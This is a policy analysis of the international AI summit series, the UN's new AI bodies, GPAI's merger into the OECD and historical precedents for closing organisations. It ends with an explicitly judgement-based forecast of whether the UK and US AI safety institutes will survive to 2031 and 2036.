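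A series may also suffer if people associate it too closely with its founder. Biden's summit began as a campaign promise, and many participants thought its format and guest list mainly reflected American interests. Trump had little reason to continue it. The G7 and G20 each had a second host within about a year, and later French and American presidents didn't have to treat either series as a predecessor's personal project.

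The cyberspace conferences do not fit this explanation. They were first known as the "London Process", but by 2015 they had a neutral name and the Dutch had adapted them. Hague, their founder, left the Foreign Office in July 2014, and two more conferences took place without him. The series then lapsed, after each new host had organised its own event and none had secured a lasting line of future hosts.

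## Is the AI summit series still active?

The AI summit series is still active. It has met once every calendar year since 2023. Switzerland is due to host the fifth summit in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates has agreed to host another in 2028. But safety is no longer the series' main subject, and Barbados and the UN held a separate summit on AI safety in November 2026.

### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

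Each summit's host chooses its title and agenda. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page on the website of Indian technology policy specialist Sunil Abraham, lists the dates of the first three summits and the countries that took part.

| Summit | Dates | Main subject | Took part | Endorsed the declaration | Time since previous summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Risks from the most advanced models | About 28 countries and the EU | 28 countries and the EU | – |
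| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries | Ten countries and the EU | 7 months |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | Open and inclusive AI | More than 100 countries | 61 signatories | 9 months |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | Access to AI and its use in development | More than 100 countries | 91 countries and organisations | 12 months |
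| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Innovation and trust | – | – | 16 months |

Leaders met online for the Seoul summit, and only ten countries and the EU endorsed their declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU backed a separate statement the next day, which is probably the source of Abraham's figure. The Paris declaration had more supporters, including China, India and the African Union, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), but the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

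New Delhi was by far the largest of the four. Before it opened, the Indian prime minister's office expected more than 20 heads of state and government, about 60 ministers and vice-ministers, and more than 500 AI leaders (PMINDIA's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February*). *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts total attendance in the hundreds of thousands. That figure is not comparable with attendance at the earlier summits, because New Delhi also had a large exhibition. The event also attracted money. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, described a $200 billion boost for India.

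The number of signatories kept rising after the summit, from 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February to 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined (IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026)). This time every G7 member signed, including the United States and Britain (Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026)).

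The official text from the AI Impact Summit (2026) was easy to sign. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times, and "safety" does not appear. Under seven headings, from job skills to energy efficiency, the governments mostly took note of voluntary projects, including a collection of successful uses of AI for other countries to copy and a shared store of technical tools and tests. On the dangers, they agreed only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Aletihad (2026) called this a cautious tone.

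Swiss preparations for the Geneva summit are well advanced. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and describes a programme of preparatory events open to governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of coordination. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the expected cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. That is less than half of what the Dutch budgeted for their cyberspace conference in 2015, so hosting an AI summit need not be too expensive for a medium-sized country.

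Switzerland also volunteered early, offering to host in June 2025, eight months before the New Delhi summit (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025)). The UAE will co-chair the Geneva summit before hosting its own (Sharjah 24, *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026)). Swiss President Guy Parmelin discussed the preparations with Narendra Modi, whose country hosted the previous summit, in New Delhi in October 2026 (Free Press Journal, *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026)).

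Unlike the cyberspace conferences, the AI summits therefore have a future host with time to prepare and another host after that. The Swiss commitment also doesn't depend much on one leader. The Swiss presidency changes hands every year, so Parmelin will no longer be president when the summit meets, but the whole seven-member government decided to host it.

### What became of the earlier promises?

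The AI summits have no permanent staff to check whether governments and companies keep the promises they make there, and hosts have little reason to report on what other hosts achieved. The New Delhi declaration does not mention Bletchley, Seoul or Paris. It also does not mention the International AI Safety Report or the institute network, although both came out of earlier summits.

The most concrete promises can still be checked. Governments requested the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. South Korea and France hosted the next two summits after Bletchley, as agreed.

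Governments also kept their Seoul promise to link their institutes. The resulting network has jointly tested AI models and no longer needs a summit to give it work or bring its members together.

Sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks from their models. Several did, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But all three had published something similar before the summit, so it was only partly responsible. Its main contribution was probably getting more companies, from several countries, to accept the same basic practice.

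At New Delhi, the companies agreed to share evidence on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and productivity, and to help improve tests of how well AI works in different languages and cultures. Better tests in neglected languages could help somewhat with safety, since a model may behave differently in Hindi than in English. But neither promise covers what a company should do if its model turns out to be dangerous.

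These cases are all easy to judge, because anyone can see whether a report came out or a network met. A promise to make AI more inclusive is harder to judge because it has no deadline and no agreed test. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), which draws on a consultation about the next summit, found "clear frustration" with summits that produce principles without carrying them out. Those consulted wanted the Geneva summit to go further than another declaration.

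### Life, stagnation, change or decline?

Gray would judge the series by comparing its recent meetings and output with its own past. The number of meetings per year is steady, with one summit each year from 2023 to 2026 and one planned for each of the next two years. However, each gap between summits has been longer than the one before, and the gap before Geneva will be more than twice as long as the gap before Seoul.

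The lengthening gaps between summits are only a mild warning sign. Britain and South Korea planned the Seoul summit as a smaller event to keep up momentum, so the first gap was unusually short. Leaders' summits are also normally held once a year or slightly less often. A long delay after Geneva would be more worrying, especially if the UAE postponed its turn as host.

The summits' output is harder to judge because it depends on their purpose. If they are still meant to reduce the risks of the most advanced models, they produced a good deal in 2023 and 2024 but very little in 2026, which would count as stagnation given the steady number of meetings. The New Delhi summit did well if the purpose is to help countries cooperate on AI in general, since its declaration drew more signatures than any earlier one and came with a range of voluntary projects.

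"Change" fits the series best. Gray notes that an institution can adapt by changing what it produces without producing more, and successive hosts have deliberately moved the summits to new subjects. But this judgment depends on the New Delhi projects becoming active, and governments only "took note" of most of them. If the shared collections are empty and the new networks have not met by next June, the series will look stagnant by both its old and new standards.

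The parts of the series have also begun to separate, and a single verdict hides this.

| Part | Record to December 2026 | Closest of Gray's states |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' meeting | One in each calendar year, with hosts until 2028, but on new subjects | Change |
| Companies' safety commitments | Sixteen companies in 2024; promises on other subjects in 2026 | Decline |
| International AI Safety Report | A new version before each summit since Bletchley | Life |
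| Institute network | Joint tests, guidance and continued meetings | Life |

These labels are provisional, since none of the four parts has existed for much more than three years. Still, the two parts doing best have the narrowest technical tasks, and both do most of their work outside the summits. Companies still make safety commitments, but now in other settings, above all the White House Accord.

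### Did the move away from safety help?

India's technology ministry saw the New Delhi declaration as proof of "a broad-based global consensus" on using AI for growth and social good, according to Global Government Forum. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* also welcomed the new direction as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI. On this view, the summits had to change to matter to most of the world. A country with no advanced AI companies has little to contribute to discussions about testing their models but has a strong interest in affordable computing power, skills and services in its own languages.

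The growing list of signatories, which again includes the United States and Britain, is some evidence for this view. But signing is easy, particularly when the text requires so little. Governments' willingness to host summits is better evidence because hosting takes money and effort.

Even that evidence is mixed. South Korea and France agreed to host when the subject was still safety, so the original agenda could attract hosts. Switzerland made its offer after Paris but before New Delhi, so India's agenda cannot have prompted it, although France's might have. The UAE fits the argument better because it announced its plans at New Delhi. The wider agenda probably made hosts easier to find, but there is no sign that the series would have run out of them by now without it.

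The wider agenda also gives leaders more reasons to attend, and a summit that is useful for ordinary diplomacy can survive while achieving little on its official subject for a time. At New Delhi, Parmelin spoke with the Estonian president, the Finnish prime minister, Britain's deputy prime minister and the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, according to the Swiss government. He also discussed trade with an Indian minister.

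Critics think the summits have given up too much for this support. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to give more attention to AI's security risks and the speed of its progress. Critics then called the New Delhi declaration too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026), and it contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI.

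Governments' actions later in 2026 support the critics. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called for control of the most advanced AI models, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed their call by November. Seventeen states and ten AI developers endorsed another call at a summit hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. These figures come from Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a republished UN News article. EU leaders also debated the benefits and dangers of AI in Dublin in November, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026).

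On 23 November, Barbados and the UN held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, a title very close to the one Britain had used three years earlier. More than 250 people attended from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The governments involved evidently thought that the subject could not wait for Geneva or should be discussed elsewhere.

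The Bridgetown meeting also shows why the summit series moved away from a pure safety agenda. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants wanted the most advanced models to stay under human control, but also called for regional pools of AI chips and more investment in the Global South. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Many governments seem unwilling to discuss the risks of AI without also discussing who gets to have it. The more specialised meeting also attracted less senior people from the leading AI powers. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected experts from China.

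The wider agenda has therefore probably made the summits easier to continue but less useful for their original purpose. The Geneva summit may shift some attention back to safety, because "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI is one of its two priorities. In February, Parmelin said the summit would focus on international law and commonly accepted rules (BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*), but the official outline published in August mentions neither.

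### Will the UN take over?

The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, created two AI bodies in 2025 with a single resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society.

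The Dialogue and the panel both began work in 2026. The Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, chaired by ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia. The panel presented its annual report on the opening morning, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*). That was more countries than had endorsed any AI summit declaration, although sending a delegation commits a government to even less than signing a declaration does.

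The Dialogue produced a summary by its chairs, not a negotiated agreement. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the chairs saw views converging. One was that AI holds great promise, but countries need the capacity to develop and govern it, not just access to it. Another was that unequal access to computing power, data and skills determines which countries benefit. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see the Dialogue as a rare opportunity as other channels for international cooperation shrink.

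The New Delhi summit had largely the same themes. At Bletchley, a few dozen governments discussed a technical danger that the UN had barely begun to address, so the summits had a subject of their own. They later turned to development and access. The UN has more members than the summits, more experience with these subjects and a stronger claim to speak for poorer countries. The wider agenda attracted supporters but also made the summits easier to replace.

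The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit, so a minister with time for only one meeting on AI will have to choose between them.

For now, though, the people involved treat the summits and the UN Dialogue as connected. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister whose department is preparing the Geneva summit, announced its dates at the Dialogue and said Switzerland wanted better links between rule-making, science and practical uses of AI (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). Civil society groups prepared submissions to the Dialogue during and after the New Delhi summit, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). A year earlier, France's AI envoy and a senior UAE official had co-chaired a similar meeting organised by the UN's telecommunications agency (Al Mesmar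 and Bouverot (2025), in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*). France had just hosted an AI summit, and the UAE would soon agree to host one.

The UN could absorb the summits if no country wanted to host after 2028. It already has a mandate from its members, officials who work on AI throughout the year, and a scheduled meeting. A government that wanted to stop holding summits could say, with some justification, that the work would continue at the UN.

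But the UN would find it hard to reproduce the summits' main strengths. More than 20 heads of state and government were due to attend in New Delhi, along with the heads of the largest AI companies, while the Dialogue mainly drew ministers and officials. A summit host can also choose whom to invite and announce an agreement among only those willing to sign. The United States would probably resist a transfer to the UN, since Trump was still rejecting global regulation of AI in November (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Over the next two years, the UN is therefore more likely to compete with the summits for ministers' attention than to take them over.

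The UN panel competes more directly with the International AI Safety Report than with the summits. Both review the science for governments, although the report concentrates on risks and the panel also covers benefits. The panel has the General Assembly's authority, while the report started earlier and gives more detail on the dangers of advanced models. Governments may decide they need both, but a British minister looking for savings could easily question Britain's share of the report's funding.

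The UN has also begun to work on AI safety. At Bridgetown, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight. His envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own capacity for AI safety, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. The proposal includes comparable tests, shared terms and lessons from serious incidents. The institute network works on much of this, and its ten members have more practical experience of it than anyone at the UN. They could supply the methods, and the UN could bring them to countries that have no institute.

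It is too early to know whether the framework will lead to anything. Guterres, who proposed it, leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)), so the proposal will have to survive his departure before governments have started to negotiate it.

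## What remains when a body is closed or absorbed?

When a large international organisation closes, another body usually takes over at least part of its work, but often without the staff or the money. The UN's refugee office inherited the case files of the International Refugee Organization (IRO) but started with about one five-hundredth of the IRO's budget. Closing an AI safety institute would therefore not necessarily end its work. The greater risk is that the people who know how to do the work would leave before anyone else took it over.

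### Most large organisations have an afterlife

*Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) traced what happened after 26 major organisations ended. An organisation counted as major if at least half of all states belonged to it, if it had strong powers such as a court, or if it had fifty or more staff.

Each case received a score from 0 to 3 on two scales. The first measured legal and institutional continuity, with one point if another body took on the functions for most of the same members, one if that body had a similar structure, and one if legal documents linked the two. The second measured what happened to the assets, with one point if the successor inherited property such as buildings or archives, one if it took on a substantial share of the staff, and one if all the assets transferred automatically.

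Nine of the 26 bodies were fully replaced, as when the World Trade Organization took over from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Another twelve passed on some of their functions or assets. Only five left nothing, including the Warsaw Pact and COMECON.

Datasets that count successions and mergers miss some of this continuity because they require a formal legal link. Governments often avoid such a link, since it can make the new body responsible for the old one's debts and pensions, or complicate a change of membership. Two of the main datasets differ on what happened to a fifth of the organisations that ended.

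But very little may survive. When UNESCO took over the functions of the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, it accepted a few boxes of archives but refused the staff. The Western European Union, a defence alliance, had most of its work absorbed by the EU, but only three of its officials got jobs in the new EU structures. There can also be a long gap between a body and its successor. The International Institute of Agriculture in Rome stopped work in about 1939, and its successor, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, did not move to Rome until 1951.

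Dijkstra and colleagues chose major organisations partly because these were the most likely to have an afterlife. Small bodies have less to pass on, so the share with an afterlife is probably lower among them than the 21 in 26 in this sample.

### What the UN refugee agency inherited

Governments created the International Refugee Organization in 1946 as a temporary agency for refugees and displaced people in Europe. It helped 1.5 million of them, either in camps or by resettling them in other countries. It had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949 and about $400 million to spend over its lifetime, more than half of it from the United States.

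The United States grew unhappy with this arrangement and wanted the organisation to close. It also didn't want to give more responsibility to the UN, where the Soviet Union had a strong position. The UN General Assembly nevertheless voted in December 1949 to create a High Commissioner for Refugees, but the new office received only $300,000 and no UN money for operations.

The IRO then shrank from 1,684 officials at the end of 1950 to 677 a year later, and it closed in 1952. It handed most of its responsibilities to the countries where the refugees were living, such as Germany and Italy. The High Commissioner's office, which like the IRO had its headquarters in Geneva, got the case files. The IRO also paid to keep a regional office in Shanghai open for another six months.

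The IRO's camps, chartered ships and most of its staff did not transfer to the office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees. The first High Commissioner, Gerrit Jan van Heuven Goedhart, stressed that his office was not a successor to the IRO and had a less direct role. But many refugees still needed help, and the office almost immediately had to develop activities of its own. By 1953 it had 99 officials, and it eventually grew into a large agency, against American wishes. The task outlasted the IRO because the refugee problem persisted, but much of the capacity to deal with it had to be rebuilt.

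### Why high replacement costs did not save the old bodies

Dijkstra and Debre found that 10% of major organisations had died without a legal successor, compared with 33% of minor ones. The 10% comes from a standard dataset that listed 16 such deaths. They checked the cases by hand and counted 21, which would raise the figure to about 14%, still well below the rate for minor organisations.

Governments may keep an organisation because they find a new use for its assets, or put up with its poor results because negotiating a replacement would be slow and uncertain. Its officials may also find new tasks for it or resist closure.

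When the International Refugee Organization closed, its most visible assets were temporary camps in Europe, which were of little use to refugees elsewhere. Its main funder wanted it closed, and its staff concentrated on an orderly closure. By contrast, NATO and the World Bank, which outlived their original purposes, had central headquarters and expert staff who could work on other problems.

The successors of the League of Nations' founders still wanted an organisation for collective security, but they were willing to negotiate a new one. Reviving the League would have meant asking the two strongest powers to adopt it, when the Soviet Union resented its expulsion in 1939 and the United States had refused to join. League officials could do little to resist its replacement, because the war had cut off Geneva and scattered many of them across Europe and North America.

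Even so, the UN took over the League's headquarters in Geneva, and about 200 League officials went to work for it. The League and the IRO both count as dead in the 2022 study and as having an afterlife in the 2023 one. Both can be true because governments ended the two organisations but kept parts of them.

### What happened to the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) has already been through a merger. Canada and France led its creation, and it began in 2020 with fifteen founding members. Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron had wanted an AI counterpart to the UN's panel of climate scientists.

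Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) blames the partnership's difficulties on its structure, budget and mission. Centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw the expert groups, so other members felt that the two founders were in control. Governments had joined expecting to pay little, and the resulting lack of stable funding led to frequent staff changes. The experts expected to recommend policy, but several governments wanted them only to develop practical tools. Meanwhile, the OECD, which hosted the partnership's secretariat, was producing much of what governments needed, including a definition of AI and a way to classify AI systems.

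The two merged their AI work in July 2024 and kept the GPAI name. The table compares the arrangements before and after the merger, based mainly on the plan GPAI (2024) put to its ministers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 29, including the EU | 46 countries and the EU |
| Secretariat | Separate, hosted by the OECD | Part of the OECD |
| Contribution | €54,000 | €20,000 for members that do not already fund the OECD's core budget |
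| Experts | GPAI's own group | One community with the OECD's experts, now more than 500 people |
| Expert centres | Montreal and Paris oversaw the working groups | Montreal, Paris and Tokyo advise and run projects, without a vote |

All 29 members of the partnership, including the United States, are still listed in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Countries outside the OECD, such as India and Senegal, have the same rights in the partnership as OECD members.

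What happened to the staff is less clear. The plan combined the secretariats to save money and opened future posts to citizens of all member countries, but it included no commitments to existing employees.

The expert centres lost the most influence. They have a seat on the steering group that prepares decisions, but are only observers in the body that makes those decisions. If experts want to run a project outside the official programme, they must use a separate label and find their own funding. Governments have three weeks to comment on the proposal.

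The three GPAI expert centres survived because their own governments pay for them. More than 170 people came to a workshop at the Tokyo centre in May 2025, according to OECD's *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community's Innovation Workshop*. Some older projects have also continued, including a student programme that began in 2021 and now involves all three centres (OECD, *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*). CEIMIA (2026), the Montreal centre, describes a meeting at the end of 2025 where the centres helped to plan work for 2027.

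When the partnership's ministers met in February 2026, their plans included contributing to the shared collection of tools announced at the New Delhi AI summit, according to the OECD's *GPAI Council meeting co-chairs summary statement 2026* (2026).

GPAI has therefore outlived Trudeau's time in office, and it has more members than it had under him. But its founders originally wanted a climate panel for AI, and the International AI Safety Report and the UN's new scientific panel are both closer to that than the merged partnership is.

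### What an AI safety institute could hand on

An institute's ability to test models looks more like NATO's general expertise than like a refugee camp, because intelligence agencies, regulators and outside auditors could all use it. But some parts of that ability would be much easier to transfer than others.

| Asset | What could pass to another body | What would be hard to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
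| Test methods | Software, test questions, guidance and past results | The judgement needed to interpret results and design tests for new models |
| Trained staff | Teams that move together | Teams that have broken up, especially if members have joined AI companies |
| Agreements with companies | Draft terms, contacts and working procedures | Companies' consent and their trust that the new body will protect their secrets |
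| Security clearances | Cleared staff who move to another suitable government post | Clearances that lapse, and a team able to combine secret information with technical skill |

Written methods are the easiest to preserve, but they lose value quickly because AI models keep changing. The case files that went to the UN refugee office kept their value longer because a refugee's history stayed relevant.

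The staff therefore matter most, and they are also the easiest to lose, since many might leave for AI companies during a long reorganisation. Moving an institute as a whole avoids much of this risk. When Andy Burnham transferred the British institute to the Cabinet Office, its teams could stay together and keep working for the same government. Dividing them among several ministries would have saved most of the jobs, but might have left no team able to test a model for every major danger.

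Agreements with companies are also fragile. The American centre renegotiated its agreements after its mission changed, which suggests that companies will accept new terms from a body they already know. But British and American companies have mostly cooperated voluntarily, so a successor would need to get their consent again by showing that it could keep a model secure and test it competently.

An international successor would have even more trouble. Governments could share published methods with the UN or the OECD, but they would be reluctant to share classified results, and one country's security clearance is not automatically valid in another. If a national institute closed, another agency in the same country would usually be better placed to take over its most sensitive work.

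### Is survival worth wanting?

Gray argues that a dormant body is worth keeping because governments can reactivate it when conditions change, with its legal authority, records and contacts intact.

The Western European Union, for example, had little to do after NATO's creation in 1949 and was largely dormant during the Cold War. When European governments began to want a joint security policy in the late 1980s, they already had an organisation they could use. It ran small missions in the western Balkans in the 1990s before the EU took over its main functions. Its members dissolved it in 2011.

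The argument against leaving a body dormant is that it can take the place of a working one. Dijkstra and Debre cite research showing that governments tend to keep an institution they dislike as long as its results stay above some minimum. Those governments may then never try to build a better one. A weak AI safety institute could have this effect if ministers pointed to it whenever someone asked who was testing the newest models, whereas closing it would at least make the gap in testing obvious.

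Existing bodies can also leave little room for new ones. Gray gives the example of the Association of Caribbean States, founded in 1994 with ambitious plans for regional integration. Other organisations already performed many of its intended functions, and it eventually narrowed its work to subjects such as tourism and transport. Its large and varied membership also held it back.

Whether a body is worth keeping dormant depends on how long its assets stay useful. Treaties and archives last for decades, but expertise in testing AI models could be out of date within a year. Neither the American nor the British institute has a law of its own, so keeping one open without capable staff would preserve no special legal authority. Transferring their staff to a working body and closing the old one would probably be better.

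The case for letting the summit series lie dormant is stronger. The series costs almost nothing between meetings, and a government that wanted to revive it after an AI disaster could reuse the earlier invitation lists and declarations. But if leaders had lost interest because the format no longer worked, a new forum might attract them more easily.

### What sunset and review clauses do

A sunset clause ends a body, or the law behind it, on a fixed date unless supporters win a vote to renew it. A review clause requires an assessment by a certain date, but the body continues unless opponents win a vote to close it.

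GPAI had something close to a sunset clause, because the agreement under which the OECD hosted its secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members could not agree on a new one, so they extended the old one by six months and asked a working group to find a lasting solution. The group offered a choice between a secretariat outside the OECD and a merger. GPAI's executive council approved the final merger plan on 26 June 2024, four days before the extension ran out. The deadline made governments settle an argument about control that they could otherwise have left open for years.

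The IRO shows the danger of such deadlines. It was meant to be temporary, and it closed while many refugees still needed help. A fixed date can also fall when a body's opponents are in power. Very few organisations in the full count ended this way, perhaps because few treaties have an end date or because governments usually renew those that do.

A review clause is probably safer for an AI safety institute than a sunset clause. The US Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by not funding it, and a sunset clause would give an institute's opponents another chance to close it by doing nothing. Every few years, reviewers could check whether the institute can still test the newest models, whether anyone uses its findings and whether another body could do the work better.

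The review would need the power to recommend closure. The Global Partnership on AI's merger plan invites members to review their working methods regularly, which is useful but does not require them to consider whether they still need the partnership. The review should also specify who would take over the staff, test results and company agreements if the institute closed. The International Refugee Organization had lost most of its staff by the time the UN refugee office discovered how much of their work it would have to take on.

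## How far can these findings forecast the life of the AI bodies?

The findings support rough odds for the next five years, but forecasts for the next ten would be little better than guesses. The calculation below gives the British institute about an 89% chance of still existing at the end of 2031, and the American centre about a 44% chance of existing and publishing evaluations that year. The institute network (81%) and the AI summits (63%) fall in between.

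### Which past cases should count?

A forecast like this starts from a reference class, the group of past cases used to make the first estimate. The British institute fits several reference classes because it is a government agency, a research laboratory and a body that one leader founded without legislation. The cases in a narrower class resemble the institute more closely, but there are fewer of them, and no statistical test can determine which class is right.

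| Reference class | Yearly risk of ending | Lasts five more years | Lasts ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman's US agencies, 1923–1973 | 0.3% | 98% | 97% |
| Formal intergovernmental organisations | 0.9%, then 1.3% after age ten | 96% | 90% |
| Informal intergovernmental organisations | About 1% | 95% | 90% |
| British arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 | At least 3.7% | At most 83% | At most 69% |
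| Lewis's US agencies, 1946–1997 | 3.8% | 82% | 68% |
| Leader-founded summit series that reached a fourth meeting | – | Two of four | Two of four |

Two of these rates are approximate. The rate for informal organisations is the 19 to 27 deaths in Vabulas and Snidal's data, divided by the product of 149 bodies and an average life of about 19 years. The British rate is calculated as if all 723 bodies existed from 1985, so the true risk was higher if some were founded later.

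Lewis's rate is the best starting point for the national institutes, because it includes the short-lived agencies that Kaufman missed. The British data give a similar rate for a different country, which is reassuring. Choosing a rate for the summits is much harder, because the survival rate of informal organisations would imply a 95% chance of lasting five more years, while that of the earlier series would imply 50%.

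### Other sources of error

Most of these records contain few deaths. Of 149 informal organisations, 19 died, which is compatible with an underlying death rate of anywhere from 8% to 19%. Two of four summit series survived, which would be compatible with an underlying survival rate of anywhere from 15% to 85% even if the four were a random sample, which they are not.

The AI bodies' own records add little to a forecast because the oldest bodies are only three years old. Assuming that they will keep surviving at the same rate would also be too optimistic, since American agencies faced their highest risk somewhere between the ages of five and twelve.

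The link between large staffs and survival comes from international organisations, so how well it applies to a national institute depends on what explains it. If officials save their organisation by lobbying for it, some of the effect should carry over. But if a large staff mainly reflects support from many governments, staff size is a much weaker guide to whether a body that answers to one government will survive.

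AI is also changing faster than most of the subjects in the historical data. Andy Burnham said on 30 November 2026 that AI development might soon involve little or no human work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). If so, by 2036 governments could want far more testing, or the institutes' methods could be useless.

An institute can also lose its usefulness without closing. In September 2026 the White House asked American AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer count on that access. They also see it facing growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits.

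| Obstacle | Effect on a forecast of survival |
|---|---|
| Several plausible reference classes | Widens the range |
| Few deaths in the data | Widens the range |
| A fast-changing subject | Widens the range |
| Records that miss short-lived bodies | Makes it too high |
| Projecting the first three years forward | Makes it too high |
| Counting staff and political support as separate advantages when they overlap | Makes it too high for the British institute |
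| Studies that count mergers and replacements as endings | Makes it too low for a body that could continue under another name |

### Four events to forecast

The following forecast is an original calculation that starts from published research, but most of the adjustments are judgements. The five-year forecast runs to the end of 2031 and the ten-year forecast to the end of 2036.

- **UK institute:** a British government body that inherited most of the institute's testing work still tests advanced AI models.
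- **US centre:** the centre exists on the same terms and, during 2031 or 2036, publishes how at least one named AI model performed in its tests.
- **AI summits:** national leaders attend a summit in the series in 2030 or 2031, or in 2035 or 2036 for the longer forecast.
- **Institute network:** members meet at least once during 2031 or 2036.

The first two definitions ignore a body's name because governments can easily change it. Peter Kyle needed only a written statement to Parliament to rename the British institute.

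The summit event is a stricter test than whether another summit takes place. There is perhaps a 97% chance of at least one more summit by 2031, since the Geneva summit is already scheduled. The remaining 3% allows for a war, a pandemic or a series of hosts withdrawing.

### The British and American institutes

The calculation starts from Lewis's average risk and multiplies it by a factor for each feature of the institute. A body with yearly risk *r* has a (1 − *r*)^*n* chance of lasting *n* years.

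| Step | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly risk | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| No statute | × 1.33 | × 1.33 |
| Entering the most dangerous ages | × 1.25 | × 1.25 |
| Staff | × 0.75 | × 1.25 |
| Political support, until 2031 only | × 0.5 | × 0.75 |
| **Yearly risk, 2027–2031** | 2.4% | 5.9% |
| **Yearly risk, 2032–2036** | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| **Exists at the end of 2031** | 89% | 74% |
| **Exists at the end of 2036** | 70% | 49% |

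The first multiplier is based on Lewis's finding that agencies with a statute were about half as likely to close as those without one. If half of his agencies had a statute, their risk of closing would have been about a third below the average, and the other agencies' risk about a third above it. The multiplier for age is a guess at how far the risk in the dangerous years exceeds the average for all ages.

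The multipliers for staff are much weaker than Debre and Dijkstra's results for international organisations, which would cut the British institute's risk by at least three-quarters. They are weaker because AI institutes differ from international organisations and because the effect of staff overlaps with that of political support.

That support is currently strong in Britain. In October, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This equals nearly two years of the institute's budget, judging by ABC News's comparison with the American centre. In November, Burnham offered other countries the institute's expertise and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair.

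But Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, and its ministers have often closed agencies that earlier ministers created. The calculation therefore adjusts for political support only until 2031, by halving the risk.

The American centre also has supporters, including every member of the House committee that voted on its bill, but its leadership is far less settled.

The centre's parent agency, NIST, could also continue some of the testing without it. In July, NIST launched a separate platform for grading AI models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The House committee approved a bill that would require NIST to set up a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems, according to Roll Call. Such programmes would preserve some of the work if the centre closed, but they could also make it easier to close.

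For the American forecast to come true, the centre must both exist and publish an evaluation in the year in question. There is no dataset on how often agencies resume publishing after they stop, so the calculation uses an assumed 60% chance that the centre will publish if it exists. Publication could resume because a new president will take office in January 2029 and members of Congress are already asking for the results. But some results are sensitive, and the White House may want to keep control of them. Multiplying the 74% chance that the centre exists in 2031 by 60% gives 44%, and the same step gives 29% for 2036.

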